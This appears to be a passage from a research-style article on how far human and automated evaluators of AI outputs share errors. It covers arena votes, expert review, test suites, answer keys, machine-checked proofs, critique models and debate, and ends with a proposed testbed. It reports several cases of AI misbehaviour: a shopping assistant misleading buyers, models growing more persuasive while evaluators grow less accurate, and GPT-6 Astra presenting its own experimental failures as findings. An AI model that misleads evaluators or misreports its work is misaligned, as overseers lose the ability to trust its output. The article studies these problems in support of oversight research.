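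This is a correlation, and an irrelevant link doesn't make a claim false. Replies with many links may also cover more ground, which voters could reasonably reward. A cleaner test would show one group of people a reply with irrelevant links and another group the same reply without them.

Some preferences that look like mistakes may be sensible. Voters were less likely to choose replies that cited Wikipedia (a coefficient of −0.071), but in one case, a question about sports news, the winning reply cited a news outlet with more recent information.

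### Checking the voters

Miroyan and colleagues also compared votes with accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with known answers. They gave each model the same 500 questions. Three of the ten models show the contrast:

| Model, with web search | Win rate among voters | Win rate on factual and summary requests | Accuracy on SimpleQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.7% | 68.3% | 90.6% |
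| Sonar Pro (Perplexity), large search setting | 63.7% | 59.9% | 93.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 29.3% | 30.3% | 91.2% |

Voters strongly preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro to GPT-4o-mini, though the two were about equally accurate on simple facts. The voters may still have been right, because only about a fifth of requests on Search Arena ask for a simple fact, and one model may explain or select information better than another. But a developer who saw only the votes might have assumed that Gemini 2.5 Pro was also much more accurate on simple facts.

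Three experts reviewed 100 of the votes and, excluding ties, agreed with the user 68% of the time. Miroyan and colleagues expected some disagreement, since only the user knows the intention behind a question.

Surge AI, a company that sells human-labelled data and has a rival leaderboard, reviewed 500 LMArena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one of its examples, the winning reply said that a round 9-inch cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The areas are about 64 and 117 square inches, so the voter rewarded a wrong answer. The overall figure is harder to believe, because Surge AI would have disagreed with about half the votes if voters had chosen between the two replies by tossing a coin. A rate of 52% suggests an unusual sample, a different standard of quality or a particular way of counting ties.

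In July 2026 Arena added a ranking that accounts for factual accuracy. Arena explains that checking claims by hand is slow, so votes may not always reflect whether the claims are correct. It measures factuality on a random sample of contests and combines the result with votes in a weighted score. The ranking began as an optional setting for text and search models.

A score that combines voter approval with accuracy can hide a difference between the two. With equal weights, a model that scores 80 with voters and 60 for accuracy ties with one that scores 60 with voters and 80 for accuracy. A reader needs both numbers to find out whether voters overrate a model.

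Rankings based on votes are also subject to ordinary noise. MIT researchers found that removing less than 0.3% of the ratings could change the top model on most of the platforms they examined (The Decoder, *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*).

### Web search improved both

Approval and correctness can also rise together in deployed systems. Miroyan and colleagues entered Gemini 2.5 Pro in Chatbot Arena's general ranking with and without web search, and hid the citations so they couldn't sway voters. The two versions were about even over 544 contests, of which the version with search won 143, lost 156 and tied 245. But on requests for a fact, voters significantly preferred the version with search (p = 0.012).

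On Search Arena, where users expect current information, models with search beat Gemini 2.5 Pro without search by 126 votes to 90, with 99 ties. The difference was again clearest when users asked for a fact.

Web search also greatly improved the accuracy of Gemini models on SimpleQA, to about 90%. Voters therefore preferred a change that made answers more accurate, at least for factual questions. The evidence is indirect, because nobody checked the answers that people voted on, and SimpleQA covers a narrower range of questions than voters asked. Voters may have liked the search version partly for its precise dates and figures, which could impress them whether or not those details were correct.

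## Reference answers that do not depend on the same evaluators

Miroyan and colleagues needed SimpleQA, whose answers didn't come from the voters, to find out whether voters preferred the more accurate models. An independent reference can come from people with more time, information or skill than the evaluators, from a mechanical check, or from what happens later. All of these contain errors, but a reference can still be useful if its errors don't follow the evaluators' errors.

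Suppose a reference passes a share s of right outputs and a share f of wrong ones, and c is the share of outputs that really are right. Then

share that passes = c × s + (1 − c) × f

If training changes the share of outputs that are correct (c) but not the shares of correct and wrong outputs that pass the reference check (s and f), the overall pass rate changes by (s − f) times the change in c. With s = 95% and f = 15%, a real gain of 10 points appears as a gain of 8, so the pass rate understates progress. The pass rate can rise without any real progress if training raises f, which can happen if the features that persuade evaluators also help wrong outputs pass the reference check.

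### More time and more information

Extra time removes errors that come from haste, but it helps less when people lack the relevant knowledge. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) found this in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, when they asked OpenAI's contractors to review code. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and consult manuals, and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example. They still caught far fewer bugs than language models did. The researchers attributed this mainly to short reviews, then to gaps in knowledge (of particular Python libraries, for instance), and then to the difficulty of some bugs.

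The researchers knew what the reviewers had missed because other contractors had planted the bugs. These contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each one as if they had caught it in a review. They also checked that a model reviewer missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. Somebody who plants a bug doesn't have to find it, so these labels don't depend on what reviewers can spot. People who later compared reviews of the code agreed with one another more often when they could see the description of the bug.

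Planting a bug in a program doesn't reveal the program's other bugs. McAleese and colleagues also warn that people plant different mistakes from the ones models make, so they used a second set of bugs that raters had already noticed in ChatGPT's ordinary output. These bugs are more natural, but they exclude any that the original raters missed, so they can't show much about the errors raters share.

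Planted errors can also leave the final answer correct. For *FindTheFlaws*, a collection of worked solutions with marked mistakes, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 insert errors into solutions to 95 problems, mostly in mathematics and science, and then revised the results by hand. Four of the corrupted solutions still reached the right answer, so a reference that compared only final answers would miss the errors in all four.

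### Experts

Recchia and colleagues also collected 319 multiple-choice medical questions, chosen so that GPT-4 got 80% wrong according to the official answers. Two clinicians answered each question. They could search the internet and spent a median of 29 minutes per question. On 97 of the questions, neither clinician gave the official answer. The researchers couldn't tell whether the clinicians were wrong, the official answer was wrong, or British-trained doctors follow different practice from the American doctors who wrote the questions.

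The clinicians could read GPT-4's answer while they worked, which may have compromised their independence. One clinician, who answered all 319 questions, agreed with GPT-4 on 69% of the first 149. The researchers then disclosed that GPT-4 did badly on these questions. On the remaining 170, the clinician's agreement with GPT-4 fell to 58%, while agreement with the official answers rose from 46% to 58%. This evidence is only suggestive, because the other clinicians' answers showed no significant change and the two batches contained different questions. Having experts commit to an answer before they see the model's would easily avoid the problem.

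Experts may also disagree about what a good answer is. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists first practised with the rating scales together for 90 minutes. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between replies. Values below 0.4 count as poor, and the highest was 0.295, for active listening. The lowest was 0.087, for boundaries, meaning how clearly a reply sets out the chatbot's limits. Averaging the three ratings raised the figure for boundaries only to 0.223.

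Some of the largest disagreements were about the most dangerous subjects. On a five-point scale, ratings deviated by an average of 0.60 points when the risk was supporting suicidal thoughts and by about the same amount when it was reinforcing hallucinations, compared with 0.46 points for messages about ADHD.

Much of this disagreement was systematic. One psychiatrist gave 92% of replies a 2 for boundaries, including 96% of those that a colleague had given a 4. In interviews, the strict psychiatrist wanted the chatbot to say explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional, while the lenient one was satisfied if it suggested professional help and didn't claim to provide therapy. Jafari and colleagues conclude that experts hold incompatible clinical philosophies, and that averaging their ratings gives a score that represents none of their views. The study included only three psychiatrists,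 so it can't establish how common each view is, but it shows that the choice of expert can decide whether a chatbot passes.

A narrower question might settle part of the dispute. Both psychiatrists could presumably agree on whether a reply says it comes from an AI, even if they disagree about whether it should say so.

Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on its own staff's work and grades them against a list of specific requirements. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives an example of an error that such grading can catch. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them so few tokens that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A hurried reader could easily accept that finding, but a researcher who checked the set-up would reject it.

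The following month, Epoch's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on newer models. None of the six models tested met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results. A model can therefore lead on benchmarks and still produce work below an expert's standard. It is less clear how much the grades would change with other graders or tasks. The October round used 11 tasks, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), and some, such as designing a chart in Epoch's style, depend partly on Epoch's own taste.

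### Test suites and answer keys

A test suite runs a program and compares its output with the expected result, so a confident explanation can't influence the verdict. Wen and colleagues used test suites to discover that evaluators were approving faulty programs. But a test suite covers only the cases its writers thought to include.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, compared test results with human review on 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects (*Research Update*, 2025). For each task, METR picked one attempt at random and judged by hand whether the project could accept the code without substantial extra work. The agents often wrote code that worked but wasn't usable as it stood, because it came with too few tests of its own, broke formatting rules or was of poor general quality.

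A larger study used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems that scores code by running tests. Four developers who maintain three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 contributions by AI agents, The Decoder reports. METR (2026) found that the maintainers would reject roughly half of the contributions that passed the tests, even after adjusting for noise in their decisions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human developers, couldn't revise their code after feedback, so METR doesn't treat the result as a fundamental limit on what the agents can do.

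How serious this is depends on the true reward. Many of the rejections are irrelevant if the designers want programs that produce the right output, but if they want code that a project can use, the test pass rate overstates success by about a factor of two.

Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI explains that developers often write tests to validate one particular change, so a different but equally valid solution may fail. On its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed". Mantell and Stewart report that, of the eight further benchmarks Epoch reviewed in October 2026, it verified one, marked three as flawed and lacked the information to judge four.

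Answer keys have similar problems, even when specialists write them. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the revision in June corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original set.

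Errors in an answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose 30 answers in a key of 1,000 are wrong. A model that is right 85% of the time will make about 146 real mistakes on the 970 questions with correct answers in the key, and nearly all of its answers to the other 30 will also be marked wrong. Errors in the key then account for about one in six of the model's apparent mistakes, and for about three in four if the model is right 99% of the time. Researchers who collect the questions that a strong model gets "wrong", as Recchia and colleagues did in medicine, will therefore also collect errors in the key.

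Still, a typing error in an answer key is unrelated to how persuasive a model is. It lowers a good model's score without rewarding a misleading one, so a faulty key can expose an error that evaluators share. It might not do so if models help to repair the key and reviewers accept their plausible but mistaken objections, which is a good reason for the thorough human review Epoch promised. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes the general danger that, if models and the systems that evaluate them adapt to one another, scores can rise while performance by independent criteria stagnates or declines.

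### Machine-checked proofs

Lean is a language for writing mathematics in which a computer checks every step of a proof and rejects any invalid step, however convincing it looks to a reader. For a given formal statement, f is therefore about as close to zero as any reference can get.

The remaining risk is that the formal statement differs from the one people had in mind. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, and 3 − 5 is defined as 0, so a careless formula can mean something its author did not intend. A theorem about every object with certain properties is also easy to prove if the definitions accidentally rule out all objects, because any claim about all members of an empty set is true. Lean correctly accepts such a proof even though it establishes nothing of interest.

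In November 2026, physicists affirmed the Lean version of a proof by OpenAI's AI of a result in Yang–Mills theory, which underlies modern particle physics. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, adds that the 1,147-page written proof was still unreleased. Because Lean checks the steps, nobody has to follow the written argument to know that they are valid. Someone still has to judge whether the definitions capture what physicists mean by a Yang–Mills theory. That is a far smaller job, but it relies on human judgement, and specialists who all expect the usual definition might overlook the same gap. OpenAI also chose these physicists, so a second reading by people with no link to the company would be useful.

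### Later outcomes

Liang and colleagues studied a shopping assistant that misled buyers. Checking later whether a purchase met the buyer's requirement exposed this, because the result didn't depend on how convincing the sales talk had been.

But outcomes take time and usually depend on more than the answer. Jafari and colleagues point out that the consequences of a reply about mental health can unfold over months or years. Suppose 60% of people who get good advice recover, compared with 50% of those who get bad advice. A study would need nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

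Some outcomes also never appear. A user who drops a business plan because a chatbot warned against it won't find out whether the warning was right. And if the outcome is the user's own report, it can contain the same error as the user's judgement of the chatbot. Depression questionnaires rely on self-report, so a patient may report feeling better because the chatbot flattered them, which is also why they liked it.

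### Scoring evaluators who have help

Researchers can also use an independent reference to test whether a tool makes evaluators more accurate. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed an experimental design known as sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model outperforms non-experts but not experts. The non-experts judge the model's answers with some form of help, and researchers use the experts' answers only to score those judgements. Everyone may eventually be in the non-experts' position with more capable models, but in this experiment researchers can check how accurate the judgements are.

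In 2022, Bowman and colleagues tried a simple version in which people got help by talking to the model itself, using exam questions and the QuALITY reading questions. Recchia and colleagues recount that people who talked to the model did better than either people or the model alone. They can't have just copied the model, so they must have rejected some of its mistakes. But an average score doesn't show which mistakes they adopted from the model, and everyone who used the same model would share those.

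Critique models, a more specialised form of help, read an answer and point out possible errors. In Saunders and colleagues (2022), people who saw such critiques found about 50% more flaws in summaries than people working alone. McAleese and colleagues extended this to realistic programming tasks with CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that they trained with RLHF to write critiques. On naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred its critiques to those of human reviewers 63% of the time. Reviewers who used CriticGPT wrote more complete critiques than reviewers without it, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT did alone.

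McAleese and colleagues also applied CriticGPT to answers in ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT identified a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases decided that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly poor rating. We would expect this difference if contractors overlook the same errors and CriticGPT overlooks different ones.

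The two percentages aren't directly comparable, however. The 24% comes only from answers in which CriticGPT had found fault, and the contractors had just read its argument. No independent reference showed how many of these faults were real. CriticGPT sometimes invented bugs, so some contractors may have been persuaded by a false criticism.

A critic can replace one shared error with another. If every evaluator uses the same critic, its mistakes reach all of them, and a model trained on their verdicts will learn to write answers with the flaws that the critic overlooks. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that critics may introduce new consistent biases that make RLHF worse. Training one model on verdicts given with the critic's help and another on verdicts given without it would test this directly, but they considered that too expensive and assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better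 models.

Evaluators can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason. For part of *FindTheFlaws*, GPT-4 wrote arguments about whether 648 programs were correct, and experienced programmers checked them. They found problems in 323 of the arguments that supported the correct verdict. If a study scores only verdicts, a judge who believes one of these arguments is marked correct, but may be wrong when the same bad reasoning comes up again. *FindTheFlaws* therefore records where each error is and what it is, though experts don't always agree on this. In the arguments about surgery, both reviewers objected to 598 sentences, and only one objected to another 479.

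### Debate

In a debate, two models argue for different answers, and a less capable judge decides between them. The hope is that refuting a false claim is easier than defending it, which would give the debater with the right answer an advantage. Khan and colleagues (2024) optimised debaters only for persuading the judge, without using an answer key. Human judges and weaker models both chose the right answer more often with these debates. More persuasive debaters also made the judges more accurate.

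Debaters face an opponent, which is the main difference from the seemingly contradictory study by Wen and colleagues, where models became more persuasive while evaluators became less accurate. Those evaluators heard only one side, so a misleading quotation went unchallenged unless they spotted the trick themselves. In a debate, greater skill also helps the other debater expose it. Kenton and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches on tasks including mathematics, code and logic puzzles, and found that judgements were generally more accurate after a debate than after a single model argued for an assigned answer.

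Most of the early evidence comes from multiple-choice questions about short stories that the judge hadn't read. A debater can settle many of these disputes by quoting the story. Recchia and colleagues give a reason to expect more trouble on harder questions. A model may identify the right answer from many small patterns that it can't put into words, while a wrong answer has a simple argument in its favour. Training on the judge's verdicts would then reward the answer that is easier to defend. If judges became less accurate on hard questions, an answer key alone couldn't show whether they were confused or debaters had begun to win with false arguments. To tell the difference, researchers would need to know where the errors in the arguments were.

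### A testbed that reports both scores

A direct test of the central problem would train a model on the verdicts of hurried evaluators and score it against reference answers they can't influence. Wen and colleagues came closest, but they didn't train on their hurried evaluators' verdicts.

The task should be one with a thorough check that evaluators don't have time to carry out, such as solving programming problems that have a large hidden test suite. Evaluators would have a few minutes to judge each program. The researchers would fit a reward model to these verdicts, giving it the same information as the evaluators, and optimise a language model against it. New evaluators from the same pool would then judge outputs from before and after training, and the hidden tests would score the same outputs. At three minutes each, 20,000 training verdicts would take 1,000 hours. Wen and colleagues paid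 $3 for a correct verdict on a reading question, and at that rate the training verdicts would cost at most $60,000.

Three further training runs would help to explain the result:

- Reward the model for passing the hidden tests. If correctness doesn't rise even then, the model can't learn the task, and the experiment will reveal little about human judgement. Chandna and colleagues' criticism of the reading experiment shows why this matters.
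- Use the true labels, but flip as many at random as the evaluators got wrong. If this model improves and the one trained on human verdicts doesn't, the damage came from the direction of the evaluators' errors and not from their number.
- Use verdicts from evaluators who had a critique model. This is the comparison that McAleese and colleagues couldn't afford.

Experts should also read a few hundred programs that passed the hidden tests, without knowing which model wrote them, in case training has raised f. The main results could then combine in several ways:

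| Approval | Hidden tests | Faults experts find in programs that passed | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rises | Rises | No more than before | The model improved |
| Rises | No change | No more than before | Evaluators' shared error grew |
| No change | Rises | No more than before | The model improved, but its programs became harder to judge |
| Rises | Rises | More than before | Some of the gain comes from faults that both evaluators and tests miss |

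A study that reported only approval couldn't distinguish the first, second and fourth rows, and one that reported only the test results couldn't distinguish the first from the third. The difference between the first and third rows matters to anyone who has to rely on human review.

### Questions without a reference

One objection is that such a testbed works only where someone can already get the correct answers. Developers could then train directly on the hidden tests and wouldn't need hurried evaluators. They depend on human judgement for questions that have no test suite or answer key, and they may learn little about those from an experiment on programming.

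People probably bring some of the same habits to questions with reference answers and questions without them. If a confident tone makes factual errors harder to notice in product descriptions, as Hosking and colleagues found, it may do the same in policy advice. Researchers can test this assumption on questions that have reference answers. They could use programming and science questions to estimate how much tone, length and citations raise approval of wrong answers, predict evaluators' errors in medicine from those estimates, and only then check the medical reference answers. If such predictions succeeded in many fields, it would be reasonable to rely on them where no reference answers exist.

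Existing results suggest that only some errors will carry over. Zhou and colleagues found that people accepted fewer wrong answers to easy additions and anagrams, which they could check themselves, than to most other questions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a strong preference for agreeable replies in one dataset and almost none in another. Recchia and colleagues say that a method may succeed when a task is hard because researchers hid a text from the judge, but fail when it is hard because it requires expertise.

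Some questions have no reference answer yet but will have one later. Researchers could ask evaluators to judge a model's forecasts, or its predictions of how unpublished experiments will turn out, and compare the verdicts with the results once they are known. Neither the model nor the evaluators could have looked up the answer, so this would come closer to the conditions under which developers have to rely on human judgement.
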